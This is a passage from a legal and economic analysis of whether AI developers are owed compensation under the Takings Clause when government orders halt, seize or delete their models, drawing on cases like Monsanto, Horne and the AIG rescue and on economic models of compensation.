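The FRONTIER Act would give developers more protection within the department, because the Secretary would have to show them the evidence and prove that it was adequate. But they would wait longer for court review. Until the Secretary replaced a provisional order with a final one, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the law itself. An order as short as the one in June could therefore end before any court could review whether the evidence supported it.

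The bill would also make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to halt a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer facing any other order on that ground could ask a court to declare it unenforceable. Officials might avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as foreign military use, which is roughly what Commerce did in June. Under *Darby*, the bill's explicit prohibition of other orders on that ground could also weaken a developer's later takings claim.

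Congress had enacted neither bill by October 4, 2026. If either became law in its July form, a halted developer would still have to base any claim for compensation on the Constitution.

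## Would an AI developer ordered to stop be owed money?

A developer ordered to stop training or selling an AI model would probably have no constitutional right to compensation, as long as it kept the model. Its chances would be much better if officials took the weights for the government's use. If they ordered the developer to delete the weights, the outcome would be harder to predict, because it would depend largely on whether the model was as dangerous as officials thought.

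No American court appears to have decided such a claim, so these judgements rest on older cases about mines, eggs, pesticides and other property.

### What does a developer own?

An AI developer's most valuable assets are usually its model weights and the methods it used to produce them, and it protects both mainly as trade secrets. The leading case on whether the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to submit to the government before it could sell its pesticides. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protected the data to the extent that Missouri law recognised them as trade secrets. The Court noted that a company can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, much as it can with land.

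The property right in a trade secret lasts only while the information stays secret, so an owner who reveals it to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the right. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download therefore has no trade secret in them, though it may still have one in its training methods.

The Court reasoned that a trade secret is valuable because competitors lack it, so it considered it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use its data after the government disclosed them. A halted developer is in the opposite position, because it can't use its model but its rivals still don't have it. A halt order therefore leaves intact the right to exclude others, which the Court considered central to this kind of property. The developer can answer that an advantage it can't use is worth little, especially if rivals will catch up within months. But that is a complaint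 about lost use, which courts judge under the Penn Central test.

The outcome in *Monsanto* depended on the law in force when the company submitted each set of data. From October 1972 to September 1978 the statute guaranteed the confidentiality of trade secrets, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. The Court found no reasonable expectation of secrecy for data submitted earlier or later, because the statute had no such guarantee before 1972 and put companies on notice after 1978 that officials might disclose their data.

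AI developers today are closest to Monsanto's position before 1972, since no statute promises that they may keep a model on the market. They can point out that the government had regulated pesticides for decades, while AI has no comparable history. But if Congress passed a halt law, anyone who trained a model afterwards would know the risk, so a developer would have a better claim over a model finished before the law than over one started later.

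Lawmakers could further weaken such claims by defining what a developer is entitled to. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recommends that regulators define a laboratory's entitlement to develop a model and say when it begins. The recommendation concerns due process, but the same definition would help the government in a takings case, because a permit that officials can withdraw is a weak form of property.

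The question is simpler for computing hardware. Chips are ordinary goods, and under *Horne*, the 2015 raisin case, the government would normally have to pay if it seized them. But a halt order leaves the chips in place, and the developer can often use them for something else.

Contracts count as property too, but the government doesn't take a contract merely by making it impossible to perform. In 1917 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for the following year, including steel that the Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy below the market price. In 1923 the Supreme Court refused to compensate Omnia because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. In 1988 the Federal Circuit rejected a claim by American petroleum engineers who had lost their contracts with a Libyan oil company when President Reagan imposed sanctions. Relations with Libya had been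 deteriorating when they signed, so they should have foreseen the risk.

Expected profit has the weakest protection. In *Monsanto*, the Court said a reasonable expectation must be more than a "unilateral expectation or an abstract need". A forecast that a model will earn $5 billion is evidence of the model's value, but the forecast earnings are not property.

### xAI's lawsuit over its training data

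xAI's suit against California's training-data law, AB 2013, is the most direct test so far of how the Takings Clause applies to AI trade secrets. The law requires a high-level summary covering at least twelve topics, including where the training datasets came from, roughly how large they are and whether they contain copyrighted material.

xAI argues that the required disclosure is a taking in itself and, failing that, that it upsets the company's reasonable expectations. The law covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before its enactment. This could strengthen the argument about expectations, according to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

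xAI's main difficulty has been to identify a secret that the law would expose. The day after it sued, it published a summary of its own and said that this revealed no trade secrets. Its complaint conceded that many developers use overlapping datasets and did not allege that its own were unique, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had also posted summaries, and Sokhansanj expected xAI to have to show why complying would cost it more than its competitors. Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets. But he refused a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026, criticising what he called xAI's "generalized, abstract" pleading, in a passage quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

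The company, since renamed SpaceXAI, appealed. It called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. One of its arguments is that forced disclosure destroys its property, Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports. A Ninth Circuit panel heard the appeal on November 18 and seemed sceptical, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by November 28, Popular AI (2026) noted in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

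At the hearing, the judges cited recent Ninth Circuit rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report pricing information and lets officials publish trade secrets when the public interest requires it. The court agreed that the secrets were property, but doubted that the rule treating a total loss of value as an automatic taking applies to anything except land. Applying the Penn Central test instead, it held that companies in a heavily regulated industry should expect some disclosure.

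The Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to Oregon's law as a whole and treated each future disclosure as a separate question of fact. Oregon had not yet published any of the thousands of secrets that companies had claimed. The manufacturers' trade association overstated the ruling when it told the Supreme Court in a petition that, under the Ninth Circuit's holding, drug makers can never bring a takings claim over their secrets (PhRMA 2026).

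Even a victory for xAI would do little for a developer ordered to stop selling a model, because that developer can still keep its weights secret, whereas publication ends a secret permanently. The case is more relevant to orders that make a developer reveal its weights.

### An eighteen-day suspension

The figures in this example and the next two are invented. A developer is worth $500 billion. Its newest model would earn $5 billion after costs, spread evenly over the 180 days before a better model replaces it. Officials suspend the model for 18 days, the length of the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models, and the developer keeps the weights. The developer loses a tenth of the model's earnings, or $500 million.

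| Measured against | Value | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earnings during the suspension | $500 million | 100% |
| The model | $5 billion | 10% |
| The whole company | $500 billion | 0.1% |

A court would almost certainly reject the first measure, because *Tahoe-Sierra* requires judges to consider the period after a temporary ban as well. The developer would then argue for measuring the loss against the model's value, and the government for measuring it against the whole company's. The model is the better choice if the developer prices and sells it separately. But a 10 percent loss is about what Rose Acre suffered on its diverted eggs, and Rose Acre lost its case.

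The true loss could be smaller. If 60 percent of the missing revenue moved to its older models, the developer would lose $200 million, or 4 percent of the model's value. The developer might also have withdrawn the model for six days anyway to repair a flaw, in which case the order would have caused only twelve days of losses.

Some of the losses may also result from the developer's own decisions. If an order covered only foreign users and the developer cut off everyone, as Anthropic did, the government would argue that the order did not require the developer to stop serving Americans. That argument would be weak if there was no practical way to check nationality, but the developer would have to prove this.

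The government would hardly need the emergency as a defense, because it would not have seized anything or destroyed most of the model's value. Doubts about its authority to issue the order would not help it much either, because under *Darby*, the eviction-ban case, officials who exceed their powers in good faith can still commit a taking.

The developer would very probably lose. Its best argument is that a model loses value quickly, so the developer cannot make up the 18 days later. It could add that, unlike Rose Acre, it was singled out by officials. Both points are sound, but they would help more if the loss were much larger than 10 percent.

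### Six months without training

Now suppose that the same developer is halfway through training its next model. It rents 100,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each, under a contract that makes it pay whether or not it uses them. Officials stop the training run for 182 days. The rent for that period comes to about $1.09 billion:

100,000 × $2.50 × 24 × 182 = $1,092,000,000

If the developer finds other work for half of the chips, it wastes $546 million in rent on the rest. It loses another $2 billion because rivals catch up while training is stopped, which reduces the project's value from $5 billion before the order to $3 billion when training resumes. The total loss is about $2.5 billion, or 51 percent of the project's original value and 0.5 percent of the company's.

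The order takes none of the developer's property in the ordinary sense. Developers save copies of the weights as training proceeds, so the run can resume from where it stopped. The right to use rented chips is property, but officials are not using the chips. The closest precedent is *Central Eureka*, in which the owners of the closed gold mines received nothing. If officials ran their own tests on the idle chips, the case would be closer to the wartime seizure of Pewee's coal mine, and the government would probably owe at least the rent on the chips.

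The court might also exclude the wasted rent as consequential damages, as Judge Michel did with most of Rose Acre's indirect costs. The loss would then be 40 percent of the project's value. Either figure is well below the 77 percent that the turkey farmers lost in *Yancey*.

Officials would have trouble using the necessity doctrine to justify a six-month halt, because it requires an imminent danger. They would do better to cite the Barnwell nuclear plant decision and argue that the developer never had a right to create something dangerous. Legal authority for the order could be harder to find, since a training run inside an American data centre may not export anything. But again, a good-faith mistake about authority would not defeat the developer's claim for compensation.

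The developer might have paused the run anyway. If there was a 40 percent chance that it would have stopped for the same six months under its own safety rules, its expected loss from the order falls from $2.5 billion to about $1.5 billion. The government would look for evidence of such a pause in the developer's internal emails and published safety commitments.

This claim would probably fail too, though it is much stronger than the first. *Central Eureka* was a wartime case, but a peacetime order that halves the value of one company's project while its competitors keep training places a heavy burden on that company alone. The developer could win under the *Penn Central* test if the court measured the loss against the project and thought the danger speculative.

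A start-up with no other assets would have a better chance of compensation than the large developer. The same order would cost it 51 percent of the whole company's value, and the government could not make the loss look smaller by counting other businesses.

### An order to delete or hand over the weights

American regulators have already made companies delete AI models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos. The commission had accused Everalbum of deceiving users, and the company accepted the order in a settlement. A developer that trained its model lawfully, and must delete it only because it is dangerous, has a much stronger claim to keep it than a company that produced its model by breaking the law, which has little claim.

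A developer ordered to delete a model's weights still knows how to make them. Suppose the model was worth $5 billion, retraining it would cost $1 billion, and the delay would cost another $2 billion. The developer then loses $3 billion, or 60 percent of the model's value. If the order also forbids retraining, the developer loses nearly the full $5 billion, less whatever its methods are worth for other models.

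The result would depend on what officials did with the weights and why:

| What officials require | Likely result | Best argument against that result |
|---|---|---|
| A copy for testing, as a condition of permission to sell the model | No payment | The government may not charge property for permission to sell a lawful product |
| All copies, for the government's own use | Payment | Police can seize dangerous goods and evidence without paying |
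| Deletion of a model that is in fact dangerous | Probably no payment | Locking the weights away would have been enough |
| Deletion of a model that turns out to be safe | Uncertain | Officials acted reasonably on what they knew |

*Monsanto* supports the first result. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a company which knowingly submits data in exchange for a licence has not suffered a taking, if the licence's condition is rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Scholars disagree about how far this goes, and Musser notes that some consider it unconstitutional to make companies give up property rights to get a licence. In *Horne*, Chief Justice Roberts refused to extend *Monsanto* to raisin growers. He reasoned that a pesticide licence permits a company to sell dangerous chemicals, whereas raisins are a healthy snack and selling them is not a special privilege. A developer would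 compare its model with raisins, and the government would compare it with pesticides. The government's comparison would be hard to rebut for a model that can attack computer systems, but less convincing for one that mainly drafts letters.

If officials take every copy of a model and use it themselves, the case resembles the raisin programme, because the government has the asset and the developer has lost it. The main obstacle to compensation is the Federal Circuit's 2008 ruling about medicines that prosecutors held as evidence. But those prosecutors did not use the medicines for treatment, whereas a government that uses a seized model is acquiring an asset.

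The law is less clear if officials copy the weights and leave the developer with the original. *Monsanto* treated the government's use of data as regulation, not seizure, and weights are also data, so a court might apply the Penn Central test. If the government keeps the copy secret and the developer goes on selling the model, the developer may lose only the fee a customer would have paid for the same access. If the copy leaks, the developer could lose the secret altogether.

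Deletion leaves the government with nothing, which makes it more like the destruction of the oil plants in *Caltex* or the infected cedars in Virginia. A developer could argue that deletion was a per se taking because it removed all the model's value, but a court would then have to apply the *Lucas* rule to property other than land, which the Ninth Circuit considered doubtful. The developer might do better to question whether deletion was necessary. Officials can usually stop a model and keep its weights on disconnected drives, so they would have to explain why that was not safe enough. The AI Kill Switch bill would require developers to preserve the weights, so orders under it would resemble the first two examples.

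If the model turned out to be safe, the developer could cite the 1891 decisions about healthy horses that officials had killed by mistake. Those decisions fit the situation well, but they are state rulings and do not bind the Court of Federal Claims. In the more recent *TrinCo* case, the court judged officials by what they reasonably knew at the time.

### How much of the AIG result carries over?

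Judge Wheeler found that the AIG shareholders had lost nothing compared with what they would have had in bankruptcy. The same comparison would rarely reduce a halted developer's loss to zero, because the developer receives no rescue loan and would otherwise have kept a working business.

The government could also try to reduce the compensation by arguing that the model would have caused harm if it had stayed on the market. This argument lowers the compensation only if the developer would have had to pay for the harm. In the 18-day example, if there was a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing $100 billion, and courts would have made the developer pay $20 billion of it, the developer's expected liability was $200 million. That reduces its loss from $500 million to $300 million. Other people would have borne the remaining $80 billion. Their potential losses are a strong reason to stop the model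 and support the argument that the developer had no right to sell it, but they do not reduce the developer's own loss.

The government could also argue that it would have restricted the model lawfully if it had not issued the unlawful order. Suppose officials had the power to block requests about cyberattacks but not to withdraw the whole model, and the narrower order would have cost the developer $100 million. The unlawful part then caused only $400 million of the $500 million loss. Wheeler did not address this question of a lawful alternative in the AIG case. Officials would need evidence that they would have issued the narrower order, because otherwise they could invent one afterwards.

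### Does agreeing to a request forfeit the claim?

A developer doesn't give up its claim by obeying a formal order, because obeying an order doesn't mean consenting to it. But if it withdraws a model after an informal request, it will probably have no takings claim, since it had the right to refuse.

The exception is coercive government pressure on a private company, which the Federal Circuit distinguished from mere persuasion in *A&D Auto Sales*, the car dealers' case. A phone call asking a developer to consider a delay would be persuasion, but a threat to issue a shutdown order that evening unless the developer took the model down would be much closer to coercion, particularly if officials had just done the same to a competitor. The tomato growers' defeat shows that serious financial consequences are not enough when the government has only given a warning.

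A developer that wants to cooperate without losing its claim to compensation can ask for a written order. If officials refuse, it can write to them that it is complying only because they threatened to issue an order. The letter would make it harder for the government to argue later that the company acted freely, though it would not prove coercion.

The developer's position is different if officials ask for something of value, such as free computing time, in return for lifting an order. In the 1960 shipping case, the company's consent did not excuse the government's unlawful demand. A developer could cite that case to seek the value of the computing time, though courts have mostly applied the rule to money.

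### Investors, cloud providers and customers

Under *Starr*, investors would generally have to leave it to the company to bring any claim. Lenders are better placed if their loans are secured by particular assets. In 1960 the Supreme Court ruled that when the government took unfinished boats and so made suppliers' liens on them unenforceable, it had to compensate the suppliers. A bank whose loan was similarly secured by a developer's chips could sue if the government seized them, but not merely because a halt order had made the developer less likely to repay.

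A cloud provider's loss depends on its contract. In the training example, the provider still collects its $1.09 billion of rent, and the developer bears the cost of the idle chips. But many commercial contracts excuse a party that cannot perform because of a government order. If such a clause released the developer from paying, the provider would bear the loss and have to find other customers for its chips. It would have little chance of recovering the loss from the government, because the order would have frustrated its contract without taking it, as in Omnia's case.

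Customers face the same obstacle. Suppose a software company loses $2 million because the model behind its product is unavailable for 18 days. It has lost the benefit of its contract with the developer, but the government has taken nothing from it. It could ask the developer to refund any prepaid fees, but suppliers commonly limit their liability for lost business and reserve the right to suspend a service when the law requires it. The company would probably bear most of the $2 million itself, unless it had insurance covering the interruption.

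## Does the prospect of paying make officials hesitate?

The prospect of paying compensation probably does little to deter federal officials from acting in an emergency. A general Treasury fund normally pays takings awards, so the money doesn't come from the officials or their agency. Officials have more reason to fear blame for failing to prevent a disaster or for issuing a costly order that turns out to be unnecessary. The 2008 rescues fit this account, though the best evidence from that year concerns two firms in a single week.

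### Do officials care about money or votes?

The usual economic argument for compensation is that a government that can restrict property for free will restrict too much, just as a factory that doesn't have to pay for polluting a river will pollute too much. Economists call the government's problem fiscal illusion, meaning that officials notice only the costs that appear in their budget. Miceli and Segerson (2011) explain in *Regulatory Takings* that such a government takes land whenever the public benefit exceeds the compensation, whatever the land is worth to its owner. If it owes no compensation, it will take land for even a trivial public benefit.

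Critics of this argument object that officials respond to voters more than to budgets. A factory's owners lose money when it pays damages, but an official who orders a taking does not. Taxpayers bear the cost, and a $1 billion award comes to about $3 for each American, too little for most people to notice. The owner of the taken property notices the loss at once and may be able to lobby, sue and complain to the press. Officials may therefore take a powerful company's losses seriously even if the government never has to pay for them. Compensation could even make officials bolder, because it gives their most determined opponent less reason to fight.

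An award can still matter politically if it uses up funds that voters wanted for something else. This is most likely in a small town, where one award could be a large part of the annual budget. Serkin (2006) argues that local governments are averse to risk, so the possibility of a large judgment may deter them too much. He proposes reducing the compensation they owe, letting them collect payment when their regulations benefit neighbouring communities, and making them pay when their regulations harm those communities.

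The political theory describes federal emergency orders better, but it makes less definite predictions because the result depends on which groups officials want to please. *Optimal Compensation for Regulatory Takings* (Pecorino 2011) models a society in which one group bears the whole cost of a regulation that benefits everyone. A government biased towards either that group or the rest of society regulates inefficiently if it pays no compensation. The right compensation rule corrects this, as long as the taxes that pay for it do no economic damage. If they do, the best amount of compensation may be zero.

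### What the economic models recommend

Full compensation can also lead owners to invest too much in property that the government may later take, as *The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) showed.

Suppose spending *x* million dollars on improving some land makes it worth 20√*x* million, and there is a 50 percent chance that the government will take the land for a road and demolish the improvements. The best investment for society is $25 million, which makes the land worth $100 million. An owner who expects full compensation will spend $100 million, because he gets the land's value of $200 million whether or not the road is built. The extra $75 million adds $100 million to the land's value, but society can expect to gain only $50 million of that, because there is a 50 percent chance that the government will destroy the improvements.

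An owner who expects no compensation spends the efficient $25 million. But if officials then get the land for free, they may take it for a road that is hardly worth building. Blume and colleagues recognised that fiscal illusion could make some compensation necessary. In this example, a fixed payment of $100 million would solve both problems. The owner could not increase the payment by spending more, and officials would take the land only if the road was worth at least $100 million to the public. But somebody would have to work out how much the owner should have invested.

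Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, concluded instead that the compensation rule does not affect how much owners invest. In his model, the landowners themselves authorise the government to acquire land. That may suit a town voting on its own road, but it poorly describes a federal agency acting against one company.

Miceli and Segerson suggest that the government pay the owner's full loss if a restriction costs more than it is worth, and nothing if the restriction is worth its cost. Officials who want to avoid paying would impose only worthwhile restrictions. Owners, expecting no compensation for those, would have no reason to invest too much. If the rule works as intended, the government never pays. Miceli and Segerson see a similar idea in the nuisance exception from *Lucas*, because nuisance law also compares the harm an activity does with its benefits.

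Their rule would require a court to decide whether a halt order was worth its cost, although since *Lingle* judges in takings cases have not been allowed to consider even whether a regulation works. Small disagreements would also have large consequences. If officials thought that a restriction costing $1 billion would prevent $1.1 billion of harm and the court put the figure at $0.9 billion, the government would owe the full $1 billion instead of nothing. The rule would influence only officials who care how much the government pays.

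### A halt with a 2 percent chance of disaster

In another invented example, an AI model has a 2 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. Halting it would remove the risk and cost its developer $1 billion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the halt has a net benefit of $1 billion. The halt would be worth ordering at any risk above 1 percent.

An official who considers only public safety and pays nothing will order the halt. She will order it even if the risk is 0.1 percent, which makes the expected harm only $100 million.

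If her agency has to pay the developer, she may refuse to act even at 2 percent. If the agency's annual budget were $500 million, the award would be twice that, while the $2 billion benefit would go to the public rather than the agency. Even if the developer had only a one-in-five chance of winning in court, the expected award would be $200 million. Making an agency pay the costs of its orders without crediting it with the benefits can therefore make it too cautious.

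If the Judgment Fund pays, the agency's budget is unaffected, so the official has the same incentives as if nobody paid. But society may still lose something, because taxes discourage some work and investment. If every dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 30 cents, the loss from paying the developer is $300 million. At a risk of 2 percent, the halt is still worth $700 million after that loss. At 1.2 percent, it would be worth $200 million without compensation but would do $100 million more harm than good with it.

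An official who worries about her reputation instead compares the blame she would face for each choice. If she orders the halt, she is blamed for the developer's losses whether or not it prevented a disaster, because nobody sees a disaster that didn't happen. If she does nothing, there is a 2 percent chance that she will be blamed for a disaster. She will order the halt only if the blame for a disaster would be more than 50 times as bad as the blame for a halt.

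| What the official cares about | Halt at 2% risk? | Halt at 0.1% risk? |
|---|---|---|
| All costs and benefits | Yes | No |
| Public safety only, with no compensation | Yes | Yes |
| Her agency's budget, with the agency paying | No | No |
| Public safety and her agency's budget, with the Judgment Fund paying | Yes | Yes |
| Blame, if a disaster is 20 times worse for her than a halt | No | No |
| Blame, if a disaster is 100 times worse | Yes | No |
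| Blame, if a disaster is 2,000 times worse | Yes | Yes |

Compensation could increase or reduce the blame an official faces for ordering a halt. Voters might be angrier about a halt that cost taxpayers $1 billion, but a developer that expected to be paid might attack her less. So even if she cares a great deal about her reputation, it is hard to predict whether compensation would make her more cautious.

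### Who pays a takings award?

Congress created the Judgment Fund in 1956 so that it would no longer have to approve money for nearly every court judgment against the United States. The fund is a permanent appropriation with no overall limit. It pays final judgments and Justice Department settlements that no other appropriation covers, including most takings awards.

Agencies must repay the fund for some claims, such as contract disputes and discrimination cases, but generally not for takings. If Anthropic won compensation for the June 2026 directive, the Commerce Department would therefore pay nothing from its own budget. The fund would normally also have paid the $40 billion Starr sought if the shareholders had won it.

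Any payment also comes late. The AIG trial took place in 2014, six years after the rescue, and by then Paulson, Geithner and Bernanke had all left the offices they held during the rescue. An official making a decision in an emergency has little reason to worry about compensation that may not be due until a successor is in office.

Congress could make agencies repay the fund for takings as well. That would give officials a reason to consider a developer's losses, but it would create the problem in the example, where the agency pays for a halt and the public benefits. State and local governments already pay from their own budgets, so officials in a state that halted an AI model would have more reason to worry about an award than officials at the Commerce Department would.

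### Can a firm sue the officials themselves?

A takings claim is made against the government, so the official who gave the order does not have to pay. Suits against officials personally rarely succeed. Under a 1988 law, the United States takes the place of a federal employee in most negligence suits over acts within the scope of the job. The exception for discretionary decisions then usually bars the claim.

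In 1971 the Supreme Court allowed a man to sue federal narcotics agents personally for an unconstitutional search. It has since refused nearly every request to extend that right to new kinds of cases. In 2007 it rejected a claim by a Wyoming rancher who said federal land officials had harassed him for years to make him grant access across his property. In 2022 it told judges to reject a new kind of claim if there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to decide whether to allow it.

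Even where such a claim is possible, officials have qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a clearly established right. No court has clearly established a developer's right to keep an AI model on the market, so an official who halted one would be well protected.

A suit against the government can still be unpleasant for officials, who may have to testify and disclose their legal advice. In the AIG case the government defended the equity demand as lawful, so Wheeler made it hand over confidential legal advice on that question, including material from the New York Fed's "Doomsday Book", a collection of legal opinions on its emergency powers. After the government called two of the New York Fed's outside lawyers as witnesses, Wheeler ordered their firm, Davis Polk, to produce its internal emails about AIG too. There were so many that Starr could not read them all before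 the trial ended, and Wheeler later admitted another 133 exhibits. A lawyer who remembers this may be less willing to put doubts in writing during the next crisis, which would leave officials with worse advice.

### How officials treated the legal risk at AIG

Insurance Journal (2014) reported that the lawyer who described the government as "on thin ice" was writing to colleagues at Davis Polk. In the same email, the lawyer asked who would challenge the government "on this ground". The email dates from September 17, the day after the Federal Reserve approved the loan and five days before AIG signed the final credit agreement, so officials still had time to drop the equity demand, but they kept it.

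The email is limited evidence that officials ignored legal risk. It shows only that a lawyer thought officials knew they were in a weak position. Alvarez, the Federal Reserve's general counsel, testified that he had concluded the Board of Governors could authorise an equity demand. The lawyer's question also suggests that a lawsuit seemed unlikely. Officials who don't expect anyone to sue may behave differently once they know that a shareholder will pursue a claim for years.

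Other documents show that the possibility of a lawsuit influenced how officials carried out the rescue. A few days after it began, a New York Fed attorney emailed about trying to keep things moving for fear of "a shareholder action". Alvarez said at the trial that regulators feared shareholders might endanger repayment of the loan, according to Informa Insurance News 24's *…While Regulators Were Concerned About Potential Shareholder Action*. In a document described by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI), Davis Polk lawyer John Brandow wrote that "we succeeded in finding a structure" that gave the trust control of AIG without shareholder votes.

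The threat of a lawsuit therefore seems to have made officials act faster and choose a different legal structure. Liability may lead officials to focus on avoiding legal challenges instead of making them more careful.

Officials also showed little sign of softening the terms to reduce a future award. Carrier Management (2014) reported Paulson's testimony that officials had deliberately treated AIG more harshly than other institutions. A New York Fed vice president had called the interest rate "crazily high" in an email. Wheeler thought that even concern about encouraging other firms to take risks did not justify treating AIG so much worse than other institutions.

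### Did the law stop officials from saving Lehman?

Officials gave a legal reason for not rescuing Lehman Brothers, which filed for bankruptcy the day before the Federal Reserve approved AIG's loan. They said that Lehman did not have enough collateral for a loan under section 13(3). Bernanke later said that the only way to save it "would have been by breaking the law".

The economist Laurence Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, disputes this. He estimates that Lehman needed about $88 billion to keep operating for weeks or months. It had at least $131 billion of assets that the Federal Reserve already accepted as collateral under a lending programme for investment banks.

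Ball also considers an extreme case in which Lehman had to repay everything at once except its long-term debt. On realistic valuations, its assets and liabilities were each worth about $570 billion. The liabilities included $115 billion of unsecured debt that was not due for at least a year, so Lehman would have needed to borrow at most $455 billion and could have offered $570 billion of assets as security.

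These calculations depend on how much Lehman's assets were worth during a panic. Ball accepts that the company had overvalued some of them, and other financial institutions estimated the excess at $15 billion to $30 billion. He also had years to study accounts that officials saw over a few days. His evidence about what officials said at the time is more persuasive. He found little about Lehman's collateral, and nothing about legal obstacles under section 13(3), in the surviving records of their discussions before the bankruptcy.

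When Bernanke first spoke about Lehman's bankruptcy in Congress, on September 23, he said officials had declined to commit public money because investors had had time to prepare. He did not mention insufficient collateral until October 7. In 2010 he said he regretted not having been more straightforward in September. But when the commission investigating the crisis asked him how large the collateral shortfall was, he did not provide a figure. The New York Fed's general counsel told the commission that the bank had never seriously considered lending to Lehman's parent company.

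Ball concludes that Paulson, the Treasury secretary, made the decision, that politics influenced it, and that officials underestimated the damage Lehman's bankruptcy would do. If he is right, they cited the law afterwards to defend a choice they had made for other reasons. One participant in the debate quoted in Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again…* goes further and calls the supposed legal barrier "pure spin", partly because the power to lend was so broad and a court could hardly have reviewed it. The statute did require security, so that description is too dismissive, but nobody was likely to stop the loan.

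Even if Bernanke's account is correct, it does not show that officials feared having to compensate Lehman's owners. They said they lacked the power to lend. Letting Lehman fail was also the safer choice under takings law, because the government does not take a company's property by refusing to help it. Inaction is also legally safer with a dangerous AI model. The developer may sue if officials halt the model, but people harmed by a model that officials left alone would have great difficulty suing the government for not acting. Takings law therefore gives officials a slight reason to do nothing, if it affects them at all.

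### Would a large award have changed later rescues?

The *Harvard Law Review* comment *Starr International Co. v. United States* warns that Wheeler's narrow reading of the Federal Reserve's powers could hamper later rescues, but says that awarding nothing at least spared taxpayers a potentially huge bill.

Brookings' *Starr v. United States ruling favors legality over expediency*, a 2015 commentary by Philip Wallach (not the appeals judge), predicted that the ruling would have little effect. Wallach thought officials in a crisis would care much more about stopping the panic and keeping the support of the public and Congress. He had written during the trial that even an enormous award wouldn't matter much. Congress had already limited the Federal Reserve more than Wheeler's ruling did. In 2010, a year before Starr sued, it barred emergency loans designed to rescue a single failing company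 and required the Treasury secretary to approve new lending programmes.

The law professor Eric Posner has defended compensation for shareholders in rescued firms. He thinks officials need wider emergency powers, including the power to take control of a firm, but that owners should be able to seek payment afterwards if officials treat them unfairly. Otherwise officials can favour some companies and make the owners of an unpopular one pay for a rescue that benefits everybody. This concern has some support in Wheeler's finding that the government had used AIG's assets to pay other financial firms in full, including many that were short of cash themselves.

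Posner's approach suits an emergency because it lets officials act first and leaves the dispute over money for later. It is more convincing as a way to share losses fairly than to restrain officials, since the Judgment Fund would still pay.

The rescues of 2020 do not show whether *Starr* changed officials' behaviour. The Federal Reserve lent to companies under section 13(3) during the pandemic without demanding their shares. The Treasury did take warrants from airlines and nearly 30 percent of the shares of the trucking company YRC in return for loans. But this time Congress had expressly allowed it to take equity and had barred it from voting any common stock it acquired.

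Congress had already told the Treasury to obtain warrants in the bank rescue law of October 2008, three years before Starr sued, so this need not be a lesson from the AIG case. In August 2025, the government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in return for federal grants. Intel agreed to the deal, but lawyers disagreed about whether the statute behind most of the grants allowed it. The deal suggests that any effect Wheeler's opinion had in making officials wait for clear authority before taking shares was temporary.

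### Do investment treaties discourage regulation?

Better evidence of deterrence may come from investment treaties, which let foreign investors seek compensation from a government through arbitration. Critics say the threat of such claims causes "regulatory chill", in which governments delay or weaken rules they would otherwise adopt.

In 2011 the tobacco company Philip Morris brought a treaty claim against Australia over a law requiring plain cigarette packets. Australia put the law into force anyway in 2012 and won the case in 2015 on jurisdictional grounds. New Zealand announced a similar policy in 2013 but said it would wait for the outcome of the legal challenges to Australia's law, and its parliament did not pass the measure until 2016. The claim appears to have delayed New Zealand even though New Zealand had not been sued.

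Research on the wider effect is mixed. Carolina Moehlecke found that governments were slower to adopt the tobacco measures Philip Morris was challenging while its cases were pending. Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott interviewed officials in Ontario, Canada, and found that ministries had begun checking proposed rules for the risk of trade and investment claims. But Christine Côté found no clear evidence that investment agreements had held back health, safety and environmental regulation.

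These studies mostly concern ordinary regulation, which a government can postpone for a few years while another case is decided. An official who believes that an AI model may cause a disaster this week can't wait that long. A pending claim by one developer might still discourage an official from issuing a similar order to another, particularly if she thinks the danger is small or the evidence is weak.

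## Should a halted developer be paid, and on what terms?

When officials have good reason to halt an AI model, its developer should usually bear most of the loss. The government should pay if the order was unlawful or rested on a mistake about the risk. There is also a case for covering some costs of a justified halt if the developer tested the model properly, reported the danger and obeyed the order. Congress could write these terms into a halt law even where the Constitution doesn't require payment.

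### Who should bear the cost of a precaution?

The standard argument for payment comes from *Armstrong v. United States*, a 1960 case about suppliers with liens on unfinished boats. Justice Black wrote that the Takings Clause keeps the government from making a few people carry burdens that "in all fairness and justice" the whole public should bear. A halt order seems to impose that kind of burden, since it protects everyone at one company's expense.

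But the boat suppliers had done nothing to create the problem, whereas a developer chose to build the model that officials fear. If the model is dangerous, the developer has a much weaker moral claim than Vicki Baker, whose house a fugitive happened to enter.

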